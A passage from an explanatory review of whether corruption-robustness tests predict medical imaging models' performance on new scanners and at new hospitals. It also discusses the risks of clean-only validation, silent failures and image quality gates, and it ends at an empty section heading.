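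## Does corruption robustness predict performance at another hospital or on another scanner?

A hospital choosing a model may have little to go on except the developer's test results. If these include a corruption test, the hospital will want to know what the scores imply about the model's performance on its own scanners and patients.

Suppose blur costs model A 10 points of accuracy and model B 5 points. The hospital could draw three conclusions:

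- **Size of the loss:** A will lose about 10 points on a scanner that produces blurry images.
- **Ranking:** B will hold up better than A on that scanner.
- **Benefit of a fix:** if training on blurred images halves A's loss in the test, it will also help A at the hospital.

A corruption test can rank models correctly for a new hospital without predicting how much performance each will lose there or whether training on corrupted images would help. If three models lose 2, 4 and 6 points in the test and 10, 20 and 30 points at the hospital, the test ranks them correctly but underestimates every loss by a factor of five. The ranking could also hold even if training on corrupted images helped none of the models, for instance because larger models do better on both corrupted images and the hospital's images.

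### Evidence from photographs

In the best-known study of the ranking question, from 2020, Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions, including dozens of corruptions and seven natural shifts. One natural shift was ImageNetV2, a new test set that other researchers collected by repeating the procedure behind ImageNet. All 78 ordinary models were less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set, even though its photographs had no added corruption.

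Taori and colleagues then compared effective robustness (accuracy beyond what clean accuracy would predict) on corruptions and on natural shifts. The correlation with ImageNetV2 was 0.24, so corruption robustness accounted for about 6% of the variation in robustness to this shift. Results for other shifts and for single corruptions varied widely:

| Corruption | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet (objects in unusual scenes) | Video frames, ImageNet-Vid | Video frames, YouTube |
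|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all corruptions | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Contrast | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

Taori and colleagues do not explain why the correlations were higher for video. One plausible reason is that video frames often have motion blur and compression damage. Robustness to blur predicted robustness on video frames fairly well, while robustness to fog and contrast changes hardly predicted it.

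(The single-corruption figures are for the published ImageNet-C files, which have light JPEG compression. When Taori and colleagues applied the brightness change directly, its correlation with ImageNetV2 was only 0.34, so even the file format can matter.)

Clean accuracy was a much better predictor than corruption robustness. Among the ordinary models, it explained nearly all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2, so ranking them for that dataset didn't require a corruption test. It also explained 83% of the variation on the YouTube frames.

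A year later, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, reported much higher correlations. They sorted 40 corruptions into six categories. Two corruptions tended to share a category if training on one also made a network robust to the other. They then built thousands of random suites of corruptions and compared 21 models' losses on each suite with their losses on five natural shifts.

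Suites of corruptions correlated better with the natural shifts when they covered more categories. The average correlation for suites of six corruptions was 0.67 when they covered two categories and 0.72 when they covered all six. With three corruptions from every category, the average rose to 0.75. Suites that favoured some categories over others did worse.

### Why the two studies disagree

Balance can't explain the gap between 0.24 and 0.75. On ImageNetV2, the balanced suites of Laugros and colleagues had an average correlation of 0.79, but the older ImageNet-C and its companion ImageNet-P both reached 0.86 or higher. So a standard, unbalanced suite appeared to predict performance under this shift very well, though Taori and colleagues had found almost no relation.

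The main difference is probably the measure. Laugros and colleagues used the raw fall in accuracy, which also depends on how good a model is on clean images. If better models lose less on corrupted images and also lose less on ImageNetV2, the two losses will be correlated even if corruption robustness adds nothing. The partial correlation removes the effect of clean accuracy:

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

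Here x is the loss on corrupted images, y is the loss on ImageNetV2, and z is clean accuracy. Suppose the correlation is 0.86 between the two losses and −0.9 between each loss and clean accuracy. The partial correlation is then (0.86 − 0.81)/0.19, or 0.26. The −0.9 is assumed, but the calculation shows that the choice of measure could account for nearly all of the disagreement.

Laugros and colleagues say they checked that their models had comparable clean accuracies, but their set includes an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and a large ResNeXt trained on extra images. Networks that match these descriptions have clean accuracies of 62.4% and 84.2% in the list published by Taori and colleagues.

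The low correlation of 0.24 has a weakness too, because measurement error pulls correlations towards zero when the true differences between models are this small. Nearly all the models in Taori and colleagues' list had an effective robustness on ImageNetV2 between −1.4 and +2.1 points. ImageNetV2 has 10,000 images, so an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of almost half a point from chance alone.

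The high figure is also imprecise. With 21 models, a correlation of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.47 to 0.89.

The raw correlation is relevant to a hospital choosing between finished models, because the hospital cares about raw performance, though clean accuracy may rank the models the same way. A researcher who wants to know whether a corruption test adds anything to a clean test needs the adjusted measure.

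### Driving scenes and web-trained models

More recently, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with models that label every pixel of a street scene. The models were all trained on the same clear-weather photographs, then tested on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3 and on real images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

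The overall correlation was 0.76, and they conclude that researchers don't need to collect real images of bad conditions. Their results for individual conditions are less encouraging:

| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to which real conditions it predicts. Agnihotri and colleagues used raw scores, so differences in general quality between models may account for much of the 0.76 correlation. The correlation also can't show whether performance fell by the same amount in simulated and real conditions.

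Many modern models are trained on huge collections of images from the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that these collections already contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so ImageNet-C no longer tests how these models handle something new. A high score may only mean that the model was trained on similar images.

They built a replacement from six artificial distortions that are rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. Among nine web-trained models, accuracy on the new test had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with about 10 on older robustness tests. The wider spread is an advantage because a test on which all models score about the same can't rank them reliably.

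But Li and colleagues gained this novelty by using less realistic faults, such as turning a radiograph into a mosaic, which no scanner does. A model may be robust to blur because of general ability or because it has seen many blurred images. The difference matters for faults that nobody has seen yet, but it may not matter to a hospital whose own blur is similar to the blur in those images.

### Medical models tested on both kinds of shift

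To find out whether a corruption test predicts a medical model's results elsewhere, researchers have to score the same model on corrupted images and on a real shift. Kahl and colleagues did this with LLaVA-Med, a medical vision-language model that they had retrained on questions about CT and MRI slices. They measured relative robustness, the share of its original performance that the model keeps:

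$$RR = 1 - \frac{P_{clean} - P_{shifted}}{P_{clean}} = \frac{P_{shifted}}{P_{clean}}$$

The corruption test applied blur, brightness changes and noise to the ordinary test images. Each corruption had a 50% chance of being used, and every image got at least one. One real shift switched the images to X-rays, and the other used questions about organ size, a type of question left out of training. The model kept less of its performance under each real shift than under medium-strength corruptions.

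This shows that a corruption test can underestimate a real loss in performance, but these shifts are hard for corruptions to imitate. A change from CT and MRI to X-rays is much larger than a change of scanner, and a new type of question doesn't alter the image at all. The real shift also changed the test questions, which the corruptions did not, so the X-ray questions may have been harder. Testing a single model on a single dataset also can't show whether corruptions rank models correctly.

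In their wider study of retraining methods, no method was consistently the most robust, and the results varied more between shifts than between methods. A ranking from one real shift may therefore not hold for others, so a corruption test is unlikely to predict the rankings on all of them.

Work on endoscopy has come close to directly comparing artificial corruption with real image degradation. *DepthPolyp* (2026) tests five networks that outline bowel polyps, using "clean" and "noisy" images. The noisy set combines artificially degraded images with real video that has motion blur, poor focus and reflections. Separate scores for these two parts would show whether the networks rank in the same order on both, which a pooled score can't show.

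*Training-Time Optical Priors for Wireless Capsule Endoscopy Classification* (2026) includes both an evaluation across camera vendors and a test with nine changes to the images, including compression, noise and brightness. It tests two versions of one network on the changed images, one with an extra input that estimates where there is blood and one without. A rank correlation across two models is always +1 or −1, so it would be very weak evidence on whether corruption robustness predicts performance across vendors.

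Other researchers rely on corruptions alone to represent real faults. For example, *Representation-driven Endoscopic Visual Embedding Alignment for Latent Generation* (2026) describes a "robustness" set of 819 images for Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. The set contains three copies of each of 273 test images, and each copy has one to five corruptions.

Navarro and colleagues' comparison of two CT networks offers a little evidence that corruption robustness predicts performance on other data. The network with self-supervised pretraining did better on nearly all the corruptions and also on a different CT dataset. But with only two networks, the corruption test had a 50% chance of picking the better one by luck.

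There is therefore little direct medical evidence. None of these comparisons can give a useful rank correlation, because they involve too few models or mix the two kinds of image. Even with 10 models, a correlation of 0.6 between scores on corruptions and scores at a new hospital would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.89. A convincing study would need dozens of models and several hospitals, and would have to test whether corruption scores improve predictions based on clean accuracy alone.

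### How much a new scanner costs

The evidence is better on how much performance medical models lose when the scanner changes. In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) split each of seven public datasets by scanner manufacturer, trained a separate network on each part, and tested both networks on both parts. They repeated this 10 times and averaged the AUC.

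Performance fell in 11 of the 14 settings. The table shows how AUC changed for six of the datasets when a network trained on one manufacturer's images was tested on the other's.

| Images and task | Manufacturers | First to second | Second to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT, malignant nodule | GE, other | −0.032 | −0.048 |
| Head and neck CT, tumour | GE, other | −0.018 | −0.015 |
| Throat cancer CT, HPV status | GE, Toshiba | +0.002 | +0.013 |
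| Prostate MRI, tumour | Siemens, other | −0.286 | −0.035 |
| Breast MRI, cancer stage | GE, Siemens | −0.072 | +0.005 |
| Chest X-ray, enlarged heart | "3", "5" (anonymised) | −0.018 | −0.116 |

The average change was −0.097 for MRI, −0.067 for X-rays and −0.02 for CT. Guo and colleagues suggest that CT is more standardised, whereas MRI operators can change many settings that affect contrast.

That explanation is plausible, but the MRI average depends heavily on one result. The prostate network trained on Siemens scans fell from 0.791 to 0.505, which is no better than guessing. Without this result, the MRI average would be −0.034, about half the X-ray figure. The result also needs checking because it conflicts with the appendix, which says that networks trained on Siemens scans did well on the other scanners and that networks trained on the other scanners had trouble with Siemens scans.

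The table also mixes the effects of changing scanners and changing patients, since each network's second test set differs in both. Comparing two networks on the same test set avoids this problem. On the Siemens breast scans, the network trained on Siemens images scored 0.791 and the one trained on GE images scored 0.764. On the GE scans, the Siemens network scored 0.796 and the GE network scored 0.836. The Siemens network's gain of 0.005 on GE scans therefore probably reflects easier test cases rather than a benefit from changing scanners.

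By this comparison, the network trained on the matching manufacturer won 11 of the 12 times. (It isn't a perfect test either, because one manufacturer may have supplied more training images than the other.)

Guo and colleagues didn't test these networks on a corruption suite, so their study can't show whether one would have predicted the losses. To match their results, a suite meant to represent a new scanner should usually predict small losses for CT and allow for an occasional collapse in performance for MRI.

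### How often performance falls at other hospitals

A different hospital usually has different patients and working practices as well as a different scanner. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, found 77 studies that allowed a direct comparison of internal and external results. Performance fell by 6% on average on external data, with changes ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% reduction. It fell by more than 10% in 17 of the studies.

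Another review seems to have found much the same. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* cites a systematic review in which 80% of algorithms did worse on external data and 24% did substantially worse. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* reports a substantial fall in nearly 25%, which it defines as more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both papers are probably describing the same review, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence.

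These averages may be too optimistic, because most developers publish no external results, and those who do may be the ones with good results. But some of the fall may not be due to the new hospital. If a developer tuned a model too closely to its own test images, the internal result was already too high.

An average loss of 6% is much smaller than many losses on corruption suites. The models and measures differ, but part of the reason is probably that a suite's average gives mild and severe damage equal weight, so it isn't a reliable forecast. Kahl and colleagues found that real shifts did more harm than medium corruptions, so a suite can also underestimate a real loss.

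A single average corruption score also can't predict different results at different hospitals. *Discrimination of ground‐glass nodular lung adenocarcinoma pathological subtypes via transfer learning* describes a CT model that had about the same precision and recall on one external dataset as it had internally, but performed significantly worse on another. Its corruption score would have been the same for both, so a tester would need information about the two hospitals to predict the difference.

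The balance between missed abnormalities and false alarms can also change. *Efficacy of a comprehensive binary classification model* describes a network that looks for abnormalities in capsule endoscopy, where the patient swallows a tiny camera. At the same operating threshold, its sensitivity fell from 97.2% on internal test images to 89.7% on external ones. Its specificity fell from 98.7% to 76.0%, which means it wrongly flagged about 240 of every 1,000 normal images instead of 13. A corruption test that reported only accuracy would not have shown this increase in false alarms.

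Commercial products can also lose performance. *Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care* (Kumar, Dougherty and colleagues, 2025) cites two evaluations of Aidoc's FDA-cleared software for detecting neck fractures. Sensitivity was about 89.8% in one large study and about 54.9% in a later evaluation in routine practice. These figures alone don't show whether image quality, the mix of fractures or something else caused the difference.

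Some models keep their performance at another hospital or on another scanner. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists a brain-imaging model whose accuracy was 96.4% on internal data and 98.2% on MRI scans from a hospital in Jammu, India. It also lists a model with an AUC of 0.957 at a centre with a different scanner.

Two studies of throat cancer suggest that the scanner may not be the main reason models do worse at a new hospital. In Guo and colleagues' study, where all the scans came from one institution, networks that predict from CT whether a tumour is linked to the virus HPV performed no worse when the scanner manufacturer changed. *Human papillomavirus (HPV) prediction for oropharyngeal cancer based on CT* reports tests of the same kind of prediction on an external dataset, where several models did notably worse and AUCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. The two studies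 used different models, so this is only a hint that moving to a new hospital brings changes beyond the scanner.

The best of those external results also shows how a fixed threshold can fail. The model with an AUC of 0.70 detected 90.7% of HPV-positive tumours, but only 47.3% of its classifications were correct, so it must have labelled a large share of the HPV-negative tumours as positive.

### Whether a fix carries over

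Training on corruptions can greatly improve a corruption score while only slightly improving robustness to a natural shift. In results from Taori and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 41.6% accuracy on corrupted images, and one trained with the augmentation methods AugMix and DeepAugment averaged 58.3%, a gain of nearly 17 points. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a natural shift, rose by only 0.7 points, from −0.77 to −0.08.

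Robustness to brightness changes had the highest correlation with performance on ImageNetV2, but a ResNet-50 trained on brightness changes had almost the same effective robustness as its baseline (−0.28 against −0.36) and was 0.9 points less accurate on clean images. The correlation seems to come from something else the more robust models had in common.

Results were better on some other shifts. Training on JPEG compression raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on the YouTube frames by 6.3 points. Combining AugMix and DeepAugment gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other depictions of objects. These gains weren't consistent across the natural shifts.

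Training networks to resist deliberate attacks can similarly make them more resistant in a new setting but less accurate on ordinary images there. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained networks on adversarial examples in several styles of picture and tested them on a style they hadn't seen. On the PACS dataset, this training raised accuracy in the new style from 0.3% to 56.7% under attack, but lowered it from 80.2% to 75.3% on unattacked images.

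Alhamoud and colleagues also found that the visual similarity between training and test images, as measured by a standard score, poorly predicted how well robustness carried over. A hospital can't assume a model will do well just because the hospital's images look like the training images.

In medicine, Guo and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the training images of three of their datasets. This never improved performance on the other manufacturer's scans, and it reduced performance on both manufacturers' scans. But the noise may have been too strong for a fair test. They had rescaled all the images to a standard deviation of 1, and the mildest noise also had a standard deviation of 1. If they added the noise after rescaling, even the mildest noise varied as much as the image itself.

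The stain augmentation that Gao and colleagues tested on Camelyon17 improved performance at a new hospital, but it imitated a known difference between laboratories. Random noise does not imitate a known difference between scanners in this way.

### When a prediction should work

A corruption test has the best chance of predicting a loss when a hospital has a known acquisition fault and the patients, labels and disease are otherwise similar. The simulation also has to be true to the scanner. The expected loss is then

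$$\text{loss} = \sum_{k,s} p_{k,s}\,\Delta_{k,s}$$

where p is the share of the hospital's images that have fault k at severity s, and Δ is the loss that the test measured for that fault and severity. Suppose 30% of a hospital's images have level 2 blur, which costs 10 points of sensitivity, and another 10% have level 4 blur, which costs 30 points. The hospital should expect to lose 3 + 3 = 6 points.

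The hospital can check this prediction against its own results. If sensitivity falls by 20 points instead of 6, something other than blur caused most of the loss. If blur is the cause, the missed cases should also be concentrated among the blurred images. The formula assumes that each image has at most one fault. Two faults together can do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, so common combinations need their own tests.

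Corruption robustness should fail to predict performance when the mix of patients changes. Suppose a model detects 95% of large tumours and 60% of small ones. Its sensitivity is 88% at a hospital where 80% of tumours are large, but 67% in a screening programme where only 20% are large, even if the images are perfectly sharp in both places. A corruption test on the first hospital's patients would include too few small tumours to reveal this problem, and blur may also reduce detection of small tumours more than large ones.

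Corrupting images cannot reproduce the effect of a change in prevalence, which can make a model less useful even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If both are 90% and half the patients are ill, 90% of positive results are correct. If only one patient in 50 is ill, testing 1,000 patients produces 18 correct positive results and 98 false alarms, so only about 16% of positive results are correct.

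Labels can change between hospitals even when the images don't. If doctors at a second hospital label 10% of cases differently, a model that perfectly follows the first hospital's standard will be scored as 90% accurate there. A corruption test would not predict this drop, because it measures the effect of changes in the images, not in the labels.

Shortcuts are the most dangerous case because they can reverse a ranking. Side markers on a radiograph are large, bright and easy to read through moderate blur. A model that has learned to recognise a hospital by its markers may therefore lose less under blur than a model that looks for a faint lesion. With invented accuracies, the results might look like this:

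| Model relies on | Clean images | Blurred images | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side marker | 95% | 93% | 55% |
| Lesion | 90% | 80% | 86% |

The model that relies on the marker scores best on both the clean test and the corruption test, but it performs barely better than chance at a hospital with different markers.

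## What goes wrong when a model is validated only on clean images?

A model validated only on clean images can miss far more disease in use than its published sensitivity suggests. Suppose a clinic scans 100 patients who have a disease. The model detects it in 69 of the 75 patients with good images and 15 of the 25 with poor images. If the developer tests only on good images, the published sensitivity will be 69/75, or 92%. In the clinic, the sensitivity is 84/100, or 84%, so the model misses 16 patients instead of the 8 implied by the published figure.

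In general, if q is the share of diseased patients whose images are poor, the sensitivity in use is

$$S = (1-q)\,S_{good} + q\,S_{poor}$$

A test on clean images measures the sensitivity on good images but not on poor ones, where it is 60% in this example. It also doesn't measure q, which differs from clinic to clinic.

### How a test set becomes clean

Poor images can drop out of a test set at several stages, usually without anyone intending to make the model look better. The selection starts when the images are taken. A doctor performing an endoscopy chooses which stills to keep and tends to discard the blurred ones. *Challenges in Implementing Endoscopic Artificial Intelligence* (Jong, Jaspers and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers have built and tested virtually all AI systems for endoscopy at academic centres, on high-quality images taken by experts.

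Archives add further selection. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, used seven test sets of skin images, three of which contained only images hand-picked for quality. Even in one of the "non-curated" sets, when a lesion had several photographs, Young and colleagues kept the one or two that represented it best, based partly on quality.

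Researchers also remove images that nobody can read. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, Sam, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) tested software for diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes) at a general outpatient department in Liberia. The camera photographs the retina without pupil-widening eye drops. The table shows how they arrived at the group used to calculate accuracy.

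| Step | People |
|---|---|
| Enrolled | 1,612 |
| Under 18 | −23 |
| Eye condition that prevented a usable photograph | −232 |
| No gradable photograph of either eye | −159 |
| Included in the accuracy figures | 1,198 |

The exclusions removed about a quarter of the adults. Dense cataract, a clouding of the lens, was the only reason for 198 of the 232 exclusions in the third row. The share of gradable photographs rose from 73% before the exclusions to 94% in the final group.

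In that final group, the software detected 10 of the 11 people who needed referral for retinopathy, a sensitivity of 91% (95% confidence interval 59% to 100%). An eye clinic later found another case in someone whose photograph had been ungradable. There may have been more, because only 218 of the 739 people referred to the clinic for any reason went. Sam and colleagues warn that their accuracy figures don't describe the whole screening process.

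*Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy* (2023), a study from Dominica that used the same camera and software, reports a sensitivity of only 77.5% to 80.4%. In that study, 8.8% of participants had no gradable photograph of either eye.

Reviews can also exclude poor-quality images. *Diagnostic test accuracy of artificial intelligence in screening for referable diabetic retinopathy* (2023) leaves ungradable images out of its pooled results, on the grounds that including them could make the assessment of the software inaccurate. That is reasonable for measuring how well the software reads gradable photographs, but a screening programme has to decide what to do with every patient, including those whose images are ungradable.

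A less obvious filter removes images on which experts disagree. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025), an evaluation of Google's retinopathy software, included only images on which three graders reached a consensus. This makes the labels more reliable, but the excluded images are probably harder than average for the software too.

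### The same patients at three levels of quality

Jong and colleagues directly measured weaknesses that testing on clean images can hide. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect neoplasia (early cancer or the abnormal growth that precedes it) in patients with Barrett's oesophagus. The training set contained just over 1,000 still images from 15 specialist centres, taken by experts after they had thoroughly cleaned the lining of the oesophagus and expanded it so that the folds opened.

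The test used video frames from 61 other patients with neoplasia and 56 without. For each patient, a researcher selected three frames of the same place, of high, moderate and low quality, and an expert confirmed the choice. The poorer frames were blurred or badly lit, or showed an oesophagus that was dirty or not fully expanded. As in a corruption test, the patients and diagnoses stayed the same across quality levels, but here the flaws were real.

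Jong and colleagues also built a second system, designed to be more robust. The table gives the results for both.

| Measure | System | High quality | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | Conventional | 83% | 80% | 71% |
| AUC | Robust | 92% | 93% | 85% |
| Sensitivity | Conventional | 85% | 62% | 47% |
| Sensitivity | Robust | 88% | 87% | 78% |
| Specificity | Conventional | 67% | 78% | 83% |
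| Specificity | Robust | 81% | 84% | 77% |

The conventional system detected about 52 of the 61 patients with neoplasia on high-quality frames, but about 29 on low-quality frames of the same patients. Its specificity was higher on the low-quality frames, so it raised fewer false alarms. Jong and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the system's training images had no blur or poor light, and that it treated these flaws as signs of healthy tissue because they aren't features of neoplasia.

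Sensitivity fell because scores shifted downward while the threshold stayed fixed, and because the scores separated patients with and without neoplasia less well. The size of each effect can be roughly estimated by assuming that scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups. Lowering the threshold on the low-quality frames until specificity returned to 67% would then give a sensitivity of about 67%. Poorer separation therefore accounts for about 18 of the 38 lost points, and the downward shift for about 20.

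Accuracy alone could have hidden the problem, as it can with any downward shift in scores. If 5% of patients had neoplasia, accuracy would rise from 68% on high-quality frames to 81% on low-quality ones.

(The significance tests in the study compare five trained versions of each system on the same patients, so they don't allow for chance in the choice of patients. With 61 patients, a sensitivity of 47% has a 95% confidence interval from about 34% to 60%. That still leaves it far below 85%.)

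### What made the second system more robust

The robust system differed from the conventional one in three ways. It trained on about 12,000 video frames of varied quality, taken from the same group of patients as the still images. Before that, it learned from five million general endoscopy images instead of everyday photographs. It also combined a convolutional network with a transformer. Jong and colleagues tested each change separately as well, with these AUCs:

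| Change to the conventional system | High quality | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 80% | 71% |
| Varied video frames | 87% | 85% | 76% |
| Pretraining on endoscopy images | 95% | 89% | 76% |
| New architecture | 84% | 78% | 64% |
| All three | 92% | 93% | 85% |

A developer who tested only on high-quality frames would have chosen the system with endoscopy pretraining alone, because it had the highest AUC, at 95%. On low-quality frames, its AUC was 9 points lower than the combined system's. Testing only on clean images can therefore lead a developer to pick the wrong model and to overestimate how well it performs.

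Of the changes made one at a time, training on varied video frames most reduced the performance loss from poor image quality. A set of video frames no larger than the original training set gave a similar pattern, so having more data wasn't the main reason.

Simulated damage helped much less. In preliminary experiments by Jong and colleagues, training with artificial motion blur, poor focus and lighting changes didn't substantially improve robustness. They point out that such methods can't imitate a poorly cleaned or poorly expanded oesophagus. A corruption test can't either, so it would have missed part of this weakness.

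The comparison probably favours the robust system somewhat, because it was trained on video frames and the test also used them. All the images came from expert centres and one manufacturer's endoscopes, so even the low-quality frames only approximate those from an ordinary hospital. A researcher picked the frames by hand, so the study can't show how common each level of quality is. If a hospital's frames were 50% high, 30% moderate and 20% low quality, the conventional system's sensitivity would be about 70%.

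### Different photographs, different answers

To look at another weakness that a clean test can miss, Young and colleagues trained networks to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles. The networks did at least as well as dermatologists on standard measures. Their AUC was higher on curated test sets than on uncurated ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so the study is weak evidence that uncurated images make the two diagnoses harder to tell apart.

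The networks' outputs were inconsistent, though. In a set from a veterans' hospital, 79 lesions had several photographs from the same visit, for instance from different angles. For 24 of them (30%), the main network flagged the lesion as suspicious in one photograph but not in another. A test set with only one photograph of each lesion can't reveal this inconsistency.

Simple edits also led to wrong answers for 6.5% to 22% of lesions, depending on the test set. Young and colleagues rotated and mirrored the images and altered their brightness and contrast. The predicted probability of melanoma typically changed by 1.4 percentage points, enough to change the answer only when the probability was already close to the operating threshold. On the veterans' set, where the threshold was 20.9%, a fall from 21.5% to 20.1% would change the result from positive to negative.

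Augmenting the training data with the same kinds of edit hadn't solved the problem. Averaging the predictions over several edited copies of each test image didn't improve the AUC either.

### Silent failures

A model fails silently when it gives a wrong output with high confidence and no warning. Young and colleagues adjusted their networks' confidence to match their accuracy on development images. On the veterans' set, the main network's confidence implied that it would be right 90.7% of the time, but it was right only 77.2% of the time. A doctor who trusted that confidence would expect about 9 errors per 100 lesions instead of the actual 23 or so.

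The same network could only classify a lesion as a melanoma or a mole. When Young and colleagues tested it on images of two other skin conditions, its confidence was about as high as on real melanomas. They also trained networks with an option to abstain, but these were no better at identifying which cases they would misclassify.

*Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy* (2023) describes a patient with asteroid hyalosis, in which small bright particles float in the gel of the eye and obscure the retina. Specialists said they couldn't grade the patient's retinal photograph, but the software reported no retinopathy.

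Doctors may not notice when a model misses a lesion, because its output is the same as for a healthy patient. A negative result also often ends the investigation, whereas a false alarm usually leads to another examination that exposes the mistake.

The numbers are also hard to spot from inside a clinic. Take 10,000 patients with Barrett's oesophagus, of whom 100 have neoplasia, and suppose that the conventional system of Jong and colleagues judges one frame of each. (In practice it would see many frames per patient, which gives it more chances to find a lesion.)

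| Result | High-quality frames | Low-quality frames |
|---|---|---|
| Neoplasia missed | 15 | 53 |
| Alarms, true and false | 3,352 | 1,730 |
| Negative results that are wrong | 1 in 443 | 1 in 156 |

With poor images, the system raises about half as many alarms, and more than 99% of its negative results are still correct, so staff may even think it has improved.

A human check doesn't always catch the error. In *The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening* (2023), a study in Kenya, a specialist judged 105 retinal images ungradable. The first of two less specialised graders had assigned grades to 46 of them anyway, recording no retinopathy in 34. The specialist couldn't tell whether those 34 readings were right because the images didn't show enough.

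Such failures can also stay hidden in a published study. In the Liberian study, as Sam and colleagues acknowledge, the human graders assessed the same photographs that the software analyzed. If a photograph seems clear but doesn't show the lesion, the graders and the software will both classify the eye as healthy, and the study will count the software's answer as correct.

### Which patients have poor images

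Poor image quality often has a medical cause, so it doesn't affect all patients equally. A very ill patient may be unable to stand for a chest X-ray. Staff then bring a portable machine to the bed, where it is harder to position the patient or have them take a deep breath. Patients with cataracts have blurred retinal photographs because the retina is photographed through the clouded lens. People with diabetes most need retinal screening, but they are also more likely to have cataracts, which makes their retinas harder to photograph.

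When disease is more common among patients with poor images, q in the formula is larger than the overall share of poor images. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have poor images, and 12% of them have the disease, compared with 4% of the other 800. That makes 24 diseased patients with poor images and 32 with good ones, so q is 43%, although only 20% of all images are poor. With the sensitivities from the opening example, 92% on good images and 60% on poor ones, the model would detect 78% of the diseased patients.

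Studies of retinal photography have measured large differences between groups:

| Study | Group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| India, ungradable photographs | 32.5% over age 60 | 14.9% at 60 or younger |
| Liberia, no gradable eye | 35.0% with known diabetes | 10.3% of the others |
| Inherited retinal disease, gradable images | 39.0% under age 15 | 82.5% at ages 30 to 50 |
| Inherited retinal disease, gradable images | 67.7% of Asian and mixed patients | 80.2% of White patients |

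In the Indian study, Brant and colleagues found that both the software and the human graders gave lower quality ratings to photographs of older patients. Those photographs were therefore worse, at least by the graders' standard. The Liberian figures leave out the 232 people excluded for eye conditions, so the true share of people without a usable photograph was higher.

The last two rows are from *Retinograd-AI* (2025), which describes software that rates the quality of retinal images in inherited eye diseases. These differences are harder to interpret because the share of gradable images also varied with the gene responsible, from 27.1% for one to 93.1% for another. If some genes are more common in one ethnic group, the disease itself could explain part of the gap between groups. The software might also rate images from some groups too harshly. Checking this would require comparing its ratings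 with human ratings in each group.

Patients whose images tend to be poor, such as elderly patients with cataracts, are under-represented in a clean test set. A model could therefore do poorly on them and still have excellent published results.

### How quality gates work

A quality gate checks each image and rejects or flags poor ones before anyone uses the model's output. It is often a small network trained on images that experts have labelled as usable or unusable. For example, *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images* (2021) describes a gate for photographs taken during house-to-house screening in India. Two ophthalmologists labelled 3,261 images, and the gate reached an AUC of 0.93.

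The main benefit is that the operator can retake the picture while the patient is still there. In Liberia, the camera's software rated each image as "sufficient" or "insufficient", and the operator could try twice more.

Experts don't fully agree on what a gate should accept, however. Agreement between the two ophthalmologists, measured by kappa, was only 0.59, where 1 is perfect. The gate's own agreement ranged from 0.58 to 0.69, depending on its threshold. A developer can therefore make a gate strict or lenient, and gates in use differ widely:

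| Setting | Rejected by the gate | Ungradable according to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Google's software in India | 20.9% | 13.1% |
| A study of another retinal system | 36% | 16% |
| A health centre in Moga, India | 0.6% | 7.3% |

The second row is from *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025), a review that found 3% to 24% of images were ungradable in several other deployments. A strict gate sends away patients whose images are usable. In the first row, the gate rejected 947 photographs and the experts rejected 596, so the gate rejected at least 351 photographs that the experts could grade.

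The third row, from *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), shows the opposite problem. Human graders called 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, and 21 of those had cataracts. The gate caught only four of the 50 (8%), and none of the eyes it rejected had a cataract. The software graded the other 46, so silent failures can still get past a gate.

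### A strict gate in Thai clinics

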